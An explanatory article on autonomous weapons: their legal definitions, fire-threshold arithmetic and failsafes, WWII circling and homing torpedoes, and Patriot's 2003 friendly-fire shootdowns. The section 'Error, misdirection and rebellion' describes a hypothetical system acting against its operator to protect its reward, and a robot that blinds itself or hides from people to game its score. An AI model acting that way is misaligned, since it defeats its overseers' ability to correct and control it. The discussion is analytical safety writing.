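# Autonomous weapons with explicit kill objectives: how they are designed, what stops them turning on their operators, and why they are debated apart from general AI risk

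## What a kill objective is and how a weapon can turn on its own side

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have had them for decades. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) gives Phalanx as the best-known example. This radar-guided gun entered US service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. Loitering munitions, a newer kind, are drones that circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack.

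Every such weapon needs a kill objective, a machine-readable specification of what to attack and under what conditions. Engineers may write the objective as rules, or a learning system may learn it from a score it receives during training. Much of the literature on dangerous AI concerns systems that acquire harmful goals nobody intended, whereas people give an autonomous weapon its harmful goal on purpose. A large part of the safety problem is making sure the weapon attacks the enemy and not its own side.

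### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by what is left for the operator to do after activation. Its definitions have spread well beyond the Pentagon. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its designers give the operator a way to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is still autonomous because it fires if the operator does nothing. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that its users intend to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not.

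"Fire and forget" homing missiles count as semi-autonomous, although nobody controls them after launch. The Department of Defense classifies them this way because crews follow tactics meant to ensure that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The same hardware can therefore change category if crews use it differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones of the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone but, according to the company's chief executive, wait for an operator to make the final decision. The article also raises a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether a drone that then hunts for single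 tanks in the area is still engaging the group a person selected.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition that covers more weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle, so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The weapon need not contain any AI. Mines qualify, as do some loitering munitions and the close-in guns on warships, whereas the US directive excludes mines.

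No binding international definition of autonomous weapons exists, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) found no agreed definition in use in international forums. The closest is a paragraph in a report that a UN expert group in Geneva adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's chair calls the paragraph a "working characterization" in a UN transcript of the closing session, and Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as merely descriptive.

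Agreeing on a definition is hard because it determines which weapons any later rules will cover, so states argue over single words. Some wanted the test to be the purpose for which a weapon was designed. The chair recorded that the group had not adopted this and that what counts is what a system is capable of doing. A drone like the Altius might well meet that test even if its owners always keep a person in charge of the trigger. States also argued over whether a weapon must "identify" targets as well as select and engage them. The chair put the word back in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, recounts that he also added a clause to calm fears that the word would narrow the scope. Better drafting may not solve a more basic problem, which Sari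 points out: there is no accepted account of what "selecting" a target is. If an operator tells a weapon to find vehicles of a certain type and the weapon finds one, each has done part of the selecting.

### From a trigger to a learned policy

A weapon's "objective" can be a very simple mechanism or a very complex one. In a mine, it is a fixed trigger that sets off the explosive when pressure, contact or a magnetic field passes a set level. The trigger does not distinguish between people or objects that produce the same reading, so a mine will kill the soldier who laid it as readily as anyone else. Its users can protect themselves only by keeping away from it.

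A coded target class is more selective. Engineers store a profile, such as the signal of a certain air-defence radar, and the weapon compares its sensor readings with it. If the match is close enough and the other conditions hold (the right area, the right time), the weapon attacks. The profile describes physical traits and seldom includes which side the target is on, so the weapon may attack an ally that uses the same radar as the enemy, or an enemy tank that its own side has captured. But people can read the rule and check beforehand which friendly objects would satisfy it.

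That check becomes much harder with a learned policy. A policy is the mapping from what a system senses to what it does, and a learned one is produced by training rather than written by designers. The designers write a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system's internal parameters until its behaviour scores well. The resulting behaviour can reflect a different objective from the one the designers wrote into the reward function.

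The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) addressed this gap early, in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). The report borrows AI researchers' example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. It also retells a possibly apocryphal story about a network that learned to identify photographs of tanks by the weather on the day they were taken. Such a system would pass its tests but fail in the field. UNIDIR also worries that a weapon that learned to attack any unidentified moving vehicle may encounter an ambulance or a bus full of civilians when its surroundings change.

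Real designs can mix these forms. A learned classifier may identify tanks, while hand-written rules govern where and when the weapon may attack them. UNIDIR found that self-driving cars of the time also combined learning, hand-written rules and fail-safes.

### When to fire

Sensors rarely give certainty, so any objective more refined than a mine's has to settle how sure is sure enough. The simplest answer is a small utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that a system can choose the action with the highest expected number. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, B the benefit of hitting an enemy and L the loss from hitting a friend. Firing then has an expected value of p × B − (1 − p) × L, and holding fire counts as zero. The weapon should attack if

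p × B > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as p > L / (B + L). Take B = 1 and L = 20, so that one friendly loss weighs as much as twenty enemy kills. The threshold is 20/21, or about 0.95. Only the ratio of L to B matters. At L = 5 the threshold falls to about 0.83, and at L = 100 it rises to about 0.99.

Even if its estimates of p are perfect, a weapon that fires exactly at the 0.95 threshold will hit a friend, on average, once in every 21 such shots. Some fratricide therefore results from where the threshold is set, even when nothing malfunctions.

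The probability p depends on the share of aircraft that are hostile as well as on the sensor's accuracy, and it falls as that share falls. Suppose 20 of 200 aircraft in the area are hostile, and a classifier labels 95% of enemies correctly and mistakes 5% of friends for enemies. It will flag 19 enemies and 9 friends. The chance that a flagged aircraft is hostile is 19 in 28, or about 0.68, far below the threshold.

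B can also change. If the object might be a missile about to kill as many people as a mistaken shot would, stopping it is worth 20 and the threshold drops to 0.5. Weapons that defend against missiles are constantly under this pressure to fire at a lower p, and they have only seconds to improve their estimate of it.

People choose B and L, whether or not they write them down. An engineer who sets a weapon to fire at 80% confidence has valued a friendly loss at four enemy kills. The US Department of Defense tasks its research and engineering chief with overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and does not mean "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This implies a finite L, because an infinite L would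 push the threshold to 1 and the weapon would never fire.

The formula leaves out a lot, most importantly civilians. A designer could give them their own loss value, but the ICRC holds that the laws of war require people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot delegate this judgement to a machine. On that view, a number may inform a person's decision to attack but cannot replace it.

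### Error, misdirection and rebellion

A weapon can harm its own side by error, by misdirection or by rebellion. Official language tends to group these causes together. The Department of Defense counts human error, bad code, jamming, decoys and false signals as "failure", which makes sense for a policy meant to prevent every unintended engagement. But the three causes have different remedies and require different kinds of machine.

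Error here means fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. It can happen whenever a weapon has a sensor and a kill objective that a friendly target meets. The weapon may have overestimated p, or the objective may have been too broad. UNIDIR imagines weapons that come to pursue "area denial" against friendly and hostile forces alike. This would still be an error if the weapons were only attacking whatever entered the area. Such an error involves no hostility to the operator and requires no information about the operator.

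In misdirection, an enemy or wrong data causes a working weapon to attack or travel to the wrong place. The weapon can be quite simple, but an enemy has to know which inputs it depends on and be able to reach them. The enemy can spoof the weapon by feeding it false signals that it accepts as true, such as false satellite navigation, or break into its command link. A mistyped coordinate can also misdirect a weapon without any enemy involvement. A predictable weapon may be easier to exploit, so UNIDIR notes that a commander may not want weapons to behave too predictably, although a safety engineer would want predictability.

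Rebellion is a system acting against its operator because doing so scores better on its objective. This requires far more of the machine. The operator's interference must lower its score, for instance when a veto cancels a rewarded kill, and the machine must be able to take some action that would stop the interference. It also needs either enough foresight to work out that the action would raise its score, or a training history in which the action did raise it. And it must in some sense have an internal model of its operator as something that affects the score and that its own actions can affect. The model could be crude. A learned link between a radio message and a lost reward might be enough, if the system could also learn to block the message.

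Only rebellion needs such a model. A mine has nothing inside it that represents the person who laid it, and a seeker that compares radar signals with a stored profile has nothing that represents the crew that launched it. Neither can rebel, however many of its own side it kills. The closest example to rebellion in UNIDIR's discussion is another version of the cleaning robot, which hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes. The robot is hypothetical, but its behavior has the structure of rebellion because people's instructions are an obstacle to its reward.

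### Families of failsafe

A failsafe is a mechanism that brings a weapon to a harmless condition, or blocks an attack, when something goes wrong. Most belong to one of eight families:

- Arming delays keep the warhead inert until the weapon has travelled a set distance or time from its launcher.
- Limits of time and area confine attacks to a fixed period and zone, outside which the weapon must break off or ask its operator for more input.
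- Identification adds evidence about whose side a target is on, as in identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which a weapon or radar recognises its own side's aircraft.
- A human veto allows an operator to refuse an attack beforehand or stop one under way.
- Authenticated commands carry a coded proof of who sent them, so that the weapon rejects orders from anyone else.
- Safe states are the conditions a system falls back to after a fault, such as idling, returning home or disarming.
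- Self-destruction destroys a weapon that has missed, strayed or outlasted its mission, and self-neutralisation, a milder form, makes it inert.
- Run-time monitors are simple, verified programs that override a complex controller when it nears a forbidden condition, an approach that engineers call run-time assurance.

IFF reduces the error of mistaking a friend for an enemy, and authentication stops forged orders, but neither helps with the other problem. A veto can help with error, misdirection and rebellion, provided that the link works and the operator understands in time what is happening. It is also the only failsafe that gives a rebellious machine something to gain by acting against a person.

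UNIDIR, drawing on studies of reactors and aircraft autopilots, argues that adding redundant failsafes can also cause accidents, because each added part can interact with the others in unforeseen ways and operators who trust the backup take more risks. Military needs can conflict with safety too, since a commander who wants surprise may prefer radio silence to a link that could be used to shut the weapon down.

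## Torpedoes that came back: the first homing weapons and their interlocks

Navies relied on arming delays long before weapons could pick out targets. An ordinary torpedo of the Second World War had hardly any kill objective. It ran at a set depth, a gyroscope kept it on a set heading, and it exploded against whatever it hit. If the steering failed, it could circle back to the submarine that fired it.

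### Tullibee and Tang

USS Tullibee sank north of Palau on the night of 26 March 1944. The Navy Department Library's *Tullibee (SS 284)* relies on a statement by the only survivor, gunner's mate C. W. Kuykendall. The crew had found a Japanese convoy by radar, but squalls hid their target, a transport. After several approaches they fired two torpedoes at it from 3,000 yards, still unable to see it. A minute or two later an explosion shook the boat, and Kuykendall, who had been on the bridge, found himself in the water. He heard men shouting for about ten minutes. The other 79 men on the Navy's roster died.

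Nobody saw the torpedo turn. Kuykendall inferred that it had, because the crew knew where the escorts were and he was sure that none of them could have caused the explosion. The model of torpedo that Tullibee fired is also uncertain. *The Fate of the U-869 Reexamined, Part III* (Chatterton, Kohler and Yurga, 2009), a study of a German wreck, lists three possible models, none of which could home.

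The evidence for USS Tang is much stronger. The Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, draws on the captain's account and interviews with survivors. On 24 October 1944, in the Taiwan Strait, Tang went back to sink a transport it had crippled. The crew had spent about an hour on the last two torpedoes, inspecting the gyroscopes and checking that the steering moved freely. The first ran straight. The second curved sharply left as soon as it was fired, and the men on the bridge watched its glowing wake through half a circle. The captain, Richard O'Kane, called for emergency speed and tried to swing the boat clear, but this only moved the impact towards the stern. The torpedo struck about 20 seconds after firing.

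The roster in the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* lists 87 men, of whom 78 died. Three of the nine survivors came from the bridge and one from the flooded conning tower. The other five got out through an escape hatch after the boat settled on the bottom at 180 feet.

Tang's torpedo had a failsafe. Water flowing past the warhead turned a small impeller, which armed the exploder after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds at the torpedo's speed of 29 knots. But the impeller measured how far the torpedo had run, which on a curved course differs from its distance from the submarine. At that speed, the torpedo had run about 326 yards in the 20 seconds before it struck, and its warhead had been live for about eight seconds.

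Circling torpedoes were not especially rare. Chatterton and colleagues list at least ten other American submarines that survived one. In USS Sargo's case, the crew had forgotten to install the torpedo's gyroscope, which a torpedoman later found in its storage can. A torpedo from the British cruiser Trinidad circled back, possibly because extreme cold had affected its gyroscope, and killed 32 of the ship's own crew. The number of close calls may be higher than recorded. A submariner writing in American Heritage recalled "innumerable stories of unreported incidents" from friends on other boats.

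### Steering towards a noise

Homing added a new way for torpedoes to come back, because even one that was working properly could home in on the submarine that had fired it. The first American homing torpedo was the Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, which aircraft dropped against submerged submarines. *Part Four*, from the Naval Submarine League's history of US torpedoes, explains how it steered.

Four hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, sat around the middle of the torpedo on its left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked sound, so a propeller off to the left sounded louder in the left hydrophone than in the right. A circuit amplified the two signals and subtracted one from the other, and a motor then turned the rudder in proportion to the difference:

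rudder angle = k × (right signal − left signal)

Here k is a constant and a positive angle means a turn to the right. As the torpedo swung towards the noise, the two signals evened out and the rudder straightened, leaving the torpedo pointed at the source. The upper and lower hydrophones controlled climb and dive in the same way, but the torpedo held a fixed depth until the sound was strong enough. The designers also had to keep the torpedo's own noise from drowning out the target, which is one reason the Mark 24 reached only about 12 knots.

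An early homing torpedo's kill objective is roughly "go to the loudest propeller", regardless of whose it is. In open water the intensity of sound falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a submarine 100 yards from its own torpedo could drown out a ship 1,000 yards away unless the ship was about 100 times as noisy.

Germany's T5, which U-boats began firing in September 1943, had a similar objective. The Germans called it Zaunkönig (wren) and meant it mainly for use against the escorts that hunted U-boats. According to Chatterton and colleagues, a T5 that lost its target would search for it. It might then find a ship that nobody had selected, which brings the T5 close to the modern definition of an autonomous weapon.

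### Distance, depth and silence

Engineers on both sides knew about the danger. The Naval Submarine League describes preventing the torpedo from hitting the vessel that fired it, or other friendly vessels, as the main new safety requirement that homing created. One safeguard was the enabling run, a straight run during which the homing system could not control the rudder. Unlike an arming delay, it prevented the torpedo from homing on anything until it was some distance from the vessel that fired it.

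The T5 had an enabling run, but sources disagree about its length. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking unit, OP-20-G, mentions "an initial straight run" before homing but gives no length. *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a British wartime assessment, put the run at "about 700 yards". The figure usually given today is 400 metres, or about 440 yards. This is more likely to be right, because the British pieced their figure together from indirect evidence and marked it as probable.

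The German navy also gave its crews orders. Popular accounts often mention an instruction to dive to 60 metres and go completely silent after firing, but the wartime texts vary:

- *Current Order No. 63* (1943), from November of that year, tells a watch officer who fires when the captain is not on the bridge to order a crash dive afterwards.
- An order of 26 January 1944, which Chatterton and colleagues quote, tells boats that crash-dive after firing an acoustic torpedo from a bow tube to reach 30 metres as quickly as possible.
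- *Current Order No. 67* (1944), from November of that year, covers boats firing by sound alone from about 20 metres down. It tells them to dive at once to at least 50 metres, in case torpedoes pass overhead, and to keep below about 3 knots when firing a T5.

Diving worked because the T5 ran at a shallow set depth, which the British thought was about 15 feet against escorts, far above a boat at 30 metres. Slow running presumably helped because slow propellers make less noise. The torpedo could not distinguish friendly boats from enemy ones, so the 1943 order also forbade crews to fire at any U-boat they had not definitely identified as an enemy.

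No T5 has been proven to have sunk the boat that fired it. Chatterton and two fellow divers suspect that this happened to U-869, whose wreck two of the three had helped to find and identify off New Jersey. Steel around the control room had burst outwards, which they attribute to a torpedo's shaped charge blasting through the hull. The official American history credits the sinking to depth charges from two escorts, and the divers accept that their evidence is not enough to overturn that account. They list other U-boats that circling torpedoes may have sunk, but nobody can confirm the cause without survivors or a wreck.

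The Mark 24 torpedo had a depth limit to protect friendly ships. If it rose above about 40 feet, which is deeper than most ships' hulls reach, its depth control took over again from the homing system. As a further precaution, Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. Incidents still occurred, including one in which a Mark 24 chased the British carrier HMS Biter.

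The US Navy then adapted the Mark 24 into the Mark 27, for submarines to fire at escorts. Engineers replaced the ceiling switch with a floor switch, which kept the torpedo from homing on anything deep, including the submerged boat that had launched it. Crews fired 106 Mark 27s at enemy escorts and scored 33 hits.

### How much distance is enough

Suppose a torpedo travels at speed v and its rudder jams as it leaves the tube, so that it turns in a circle of radius R. It returns to the firing point after running 2πR, which takes

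T = 2πR / v

Tang's torpedo ran about 326 yards before it hit the submarine. If it ran one full circle, and ignoring the submarine's own movement, its turning radius was about 52 yards. It would have reached its farthest point after 10 seconds and armed at 12, when it was already heading back.

An arming delay protects a stationary vessel from its own circling torpedo on the first pass only if the torpedo travels more than 2πR before arming, where R is its turning radius. An arming run of 350 yards would have been enough for Tang, but wider circles need much longer runs. The table assumes a torpedo speed of 29 knots.

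| Turning radius | Run for a full circle | Time for a full circle | Time to turn 90° | Distance from firing point at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 yards | 314 yards | 19 seconds | 5 seconds | 71 yards |
| 100 yards | 628 yards | 39 seconds | 10 seconds | 141 yards |
| 200 yards | 1,257 yards | 77 seconds | 19 seconds | 283 yards |

A heading limit avoids this problem by stopping the motor or disarming the warhead once the torpedo has turned more than, say, 90° from its launch heading. Until then the torpedo has moved only forwards or sideways, so it cannot have come back, whatever its turning radius. On the figures above, a 90° limit would have stopped Tang's torpedo about five seconds after launch, well before the warhead armed.

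This is the idea behind an anti-circular-run device. The damage report on *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)* says the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was developing one to prevent another such loss. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the specification for the later Mark 35 homing torpedo included an "anti-circular feature". The device needs a reliable record of the launch heading. If that record came from the same gyroscope that steered the torpedo, a fault like Sargo's would disable both the steering and the failsafe.

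A heading limit suits a straight-running torpedo better than a homing one, which may have to turn right round to follow a ship. The enabling run was the T5's main protection for the submarine that fired it. The British estimated the torpedo's speed at 24 knots and its turning circle at about 150 yards across, so it could complete a circle in about 35 seconds. They also thought it could detect an escort doing 15 knots from about 300 yards.

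With a 440-yard enabling run, homing would begin about 33 seconds after launch. By then, a U-boat following its torpedo at 3 knots would be 385 yards behind it, but at 15 knots it would be only 165 yards behind. If the U-boat was as noisy as an escort at that higher speed, the torpedo could detect it as soon as homing began. The enabling run was therefore long enough only if the crew followed its orders.

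### What the interlocks changed, and what they cost

None of these measures enabled a torpedo to distinguish friendly vessels from enemy ones. The Mark 24 and the first Mark 27 used much the same circuit to steer towards the same kind of noise, and a depth switch largely determined whether they attacked submarines or ships. The interlocks restricted where and when the objective applied but did not change it, as limits of time and area do in modern policy. This made them simple enough for 1940s technology, but a friendly vessel inside the permitted zone was as much a target as an enemy one.

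Allied ships exploited the same weakness by towing noise-makers that were louder than their propellers, so a T5 would steer for the noise-makers instead. Neither the enabling run nor a deep dive prevented this misdirection. OP-20-G found that the T5 became less effective in the second half of 1944, partly because of the noise-makers.

Every interlock also ruled out some attacks on real enemies. The Mark 24's ceiling protected surfaced U-boats as well as friendly ships, so an aircraft that found a U-boat on the surface had to use another weapon or wait for it to dive. Longer arming runs would have made torpedoes fail at close range. Earlier on the night it sank, Tang hit a tanker and a transport with torpedoes fired from 600 to 700 yards. An arming run long enough to cover a 100-yard turning radius would have left almost no margin for those shots, and one that covered a 200-yard radius would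 have kept both torpedoes from exploding.

The 33-second delay before a T5 began homing hampered a U-boat most when an escort was heading straight for it. An escort closing at 15 knots would cover about 275 yards in that time. If the escort was less than about 715 yards away when the U-boat fired, it would meet the torpedo before homing began, and the shot would depend on the crew's aim, as with an ordinary torpedo. If the torpedo missed and then detected the escort's propellers behind it, it could turn and follow the ship back towards the U-boat.

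## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automatic air defence that shot down friendly aircraft

Air-defence crews cannot rely on distance to keep their weapons from hitting their own side, as a submarine crew could with its torpedoes, because friendly aircraft fly home through the same airspace as incoming missiles. The crews need a weapon that can tell the two apart, often in about a minute.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

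Patriot batteries in that war were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They had no orders to shoot at aircraft, so each aircraft had to be mistaken for a missile before a battery would fire at it.

### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. A computer joins successive radar echoes from an object into a track, which records where the object is and how it is moving. The computer compares the track with stored flight profiles. The Cove, an Australian Army website on military practice, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the relevant features. An object descending fast and straight towards the radar, for example, resembles an anti-radiation missile. Operators see only the computer's conclusion, which MIT Technology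 Review describes as an icon on a screen.

The battery also sends the object an IFF challenge. A correct reply marks it as a friend, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An enemy missile won't reply, but a friendly aircraft won't either if its transponder has failed or the battery has used the wrong codes. Patriot's software nevertheless counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

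The computer also predicts where a ballistic missile will land, which helps crews rank threats and ignore harmless ones. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a spokesperson for US Central Command, which ran the war, said Patriots did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were predicted to land.

*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot for the US Army in the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes. Crews can choose semi-automatic mode, in which the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, operators can abort an interceptor in flight. Automatic mode makes Patriot an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon exempts such weapons from its special review when they defend against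 sudden or massed attacks.

Engineers based the logic of Patriot's automatic mode on Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be confused with a warhead, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot works in lower and far more crowded airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because engaging a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for people to control step by step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army trusted automatic mode more afterwards.

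### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew of a US battery saw the symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. They challenged the track by IFF and got no reply.

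The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal says they had under a minute, were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction, which may include time before the crew had to decide and the interceptor's flight time. The crew fired, and the missile killed both men aboard, whom the ministry named in *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams*.

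No one had broken the rules of engagement. Central Command called the shot "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and the British board agreed that the crew had followed its rules. Several protections had failed at once:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad. The board thought they should have reflected only what Iraq was known to have.
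- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode, Mode 4, before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission.
- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so it had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
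- The planners of the aircraft's return route had not taken the position of the Patriot batteries into account.

The board concluded that a single Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. A short delay might also have prevented the launch, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

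The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, using "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. An Army briefing probably used the word in the same sense when it urged commanders "to avoid autonomous fire units". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the briefing separately recommended running the systems manually.

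### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In late March, an F-16 pilot got a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot mistook the Patriot radar for part of an Iraqi missile battery and fired on it. Nobody died. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that the battery's operators had been seeing false missile targets on their screens. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the F-16.

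This time the battery did not fire. It was tracking a friendly aircraft, which led the pilot to believe that an enemy was about to shoot. The pilot had no better way to identify the radar than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to identify that aircraft.

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard. Hawley recounts that they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. They apparently wanted a second look at each threat before engaging it.

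On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The officer directing the engagement ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two interceptors were launched, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s. Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board gives the decision time in seconds.

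Accounts differ on what the computer had classified. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, based on Central Command's summary, a battery mistook the jet for a missile and the command centre then marked its flight path as a missile track. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, with no real object behind it. In his account, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, better classification of aircraft would not have saved White, because the computer never classified his aircraft. The second battery's report would not have been much reassurance either, since interference can affect more than one radar.

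### An objective with no term for friends

Once a battery has labelled its threats, it has to divide a limited number of interceptors among them. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Patriot's logic is not public and may work differently, but the textbook version shows what such an objective includes and leaves out.

Let V be the damage a threat would do if it got through, p the probability that one interceptor destroys it, and x the number of interceptors assigned to it. All x interceptors miss with probability (1 − p)^x, if their misses are independent. The best assignment is the one that minimises

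the sum, over all threats, of V × (1 − p)^x

Suppose there are two threats, worth 10 and 4, and three interceptors, each with p = 0.7.

| Interceptors on the threat worth 10 | Interceptors on the threat worth 4 | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.36 = 3.36 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.11 = 10.11 |

The best allocation is two interceptors on the bigger threat and one on the smaller. A third interceptor on the bigger threat would reduce expected damage by only 0.63, whereas the first one on the smaller threat reduces it by 2.8.

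Now suppose that the track worth 10 is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The formula still assigns it two interceptors, giving it a 91% chance of being hit, while the real threat gets one interceptor instead of three. The formula has no term for the loss of a friendly aircraft, so only the identification step can keep friendly aircraft off the list.

A designer could add the missing term. Let q be the probability that a track is hostile and L the loss if it turns out to be a friend. The expected cost of sending x interceptors at it becomes

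q × V × (1 − p)^x + (1 − q) × L × (1 − (1 − p)^x)

Firing an interceptor lowers this expected loss only if q × V > (1 − q) × L, which is the firing rule given earlier for a single target. Including L would make the objective more cautious, but only if q was right. Even with L at 20 times V, a computer that assigned a 99% probability to the Tornado being a missile would still have recommended firing.

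### Four thousand friends to one enemy

In the earlier example of 200 aircraft, one in ten was hostile. Suppose instead that only 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and that a better classifier misidentifies 1% of friendly tracks and 1% of hostile ones. On average, it would flag 9.9 friendly tracks and 9.9 hostile tracks as hostile. If a battery fired at every flagged track, half its engagements would be against its own side.

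The real proportions were far worse. The Defense Science Board reports some 41,000 coalition sorties over 30 days and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio it rounds to 4,000 to 1. If IFF had failed to answer on just 1% of those sorties, 410 friendly aircraft would have been silent, compared with nine missiles, so about 98% of silent targets would have been friendly. The true failure rate is not public, but the Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that exercises had long shown the same problem, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

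Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but these were 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18%. Sorties are an imperfect measure because some aircraft never came near a Patriot, while several batteries may have tracked others repeatedly. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Board thought Patriots could have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. The error rate per observation may therefore have been tiny, though still too high.

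Theodore Postol, a physicist and longtime critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any aeroplane, because the Iraqi air force was grounded. A rule against firing at aeroplanes would not have saved the Tornado, which the software had labelled a missile. But the same reasoning applies to missiles, and the British board used it when it argued that the criteria should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. A battery should need more evidence before treating a track as a weapon that is rare in that war.

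### The operator as failsafe

The Patriot battery's crew had about a minute to stop the engagement that killed the Tornado's crew. Governments often cite this human veto to reassure people about such weapons, but to use it, the battery's crew needed a reason to doubt the symbol on the screen. They had no direct link to headquarters and no Mode 1 codes, and their main evidence came from the computer whose conclusion they were supposed to check, which limited what their check could add.

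In the example of 1,000 tracks, an operator who rejected nine in ten false alarms and approved every real threat would reduce the number of friendly aircraft fired on from about ten to about one, while an operator who approved whatever the computer flagged would save none of them. Patriot crews were closer to the second operator because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Hawley calls this unwarranted reliance "automation misuse" and reports that it was a major contributor to the shootdowns.

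The Army made the problem worse after 1991 by giving Patriot crews less training and staffing them with less experienced people, on the mistaken assumption that automation reduces the need for expertise. Crews practised set drills, which taught them to carry out an engagement but seldom to question one. They then spent long periods watching screens where nothing unusual happened. In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

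Hawley's account is partly about how he was proved right. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automatic mode, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He also offers no experiment in which better-trained crews faced the same tracks and held their fire. But the British board and the Defense Science Board support his diagnosis, since both found that crews had learned to trust the software.

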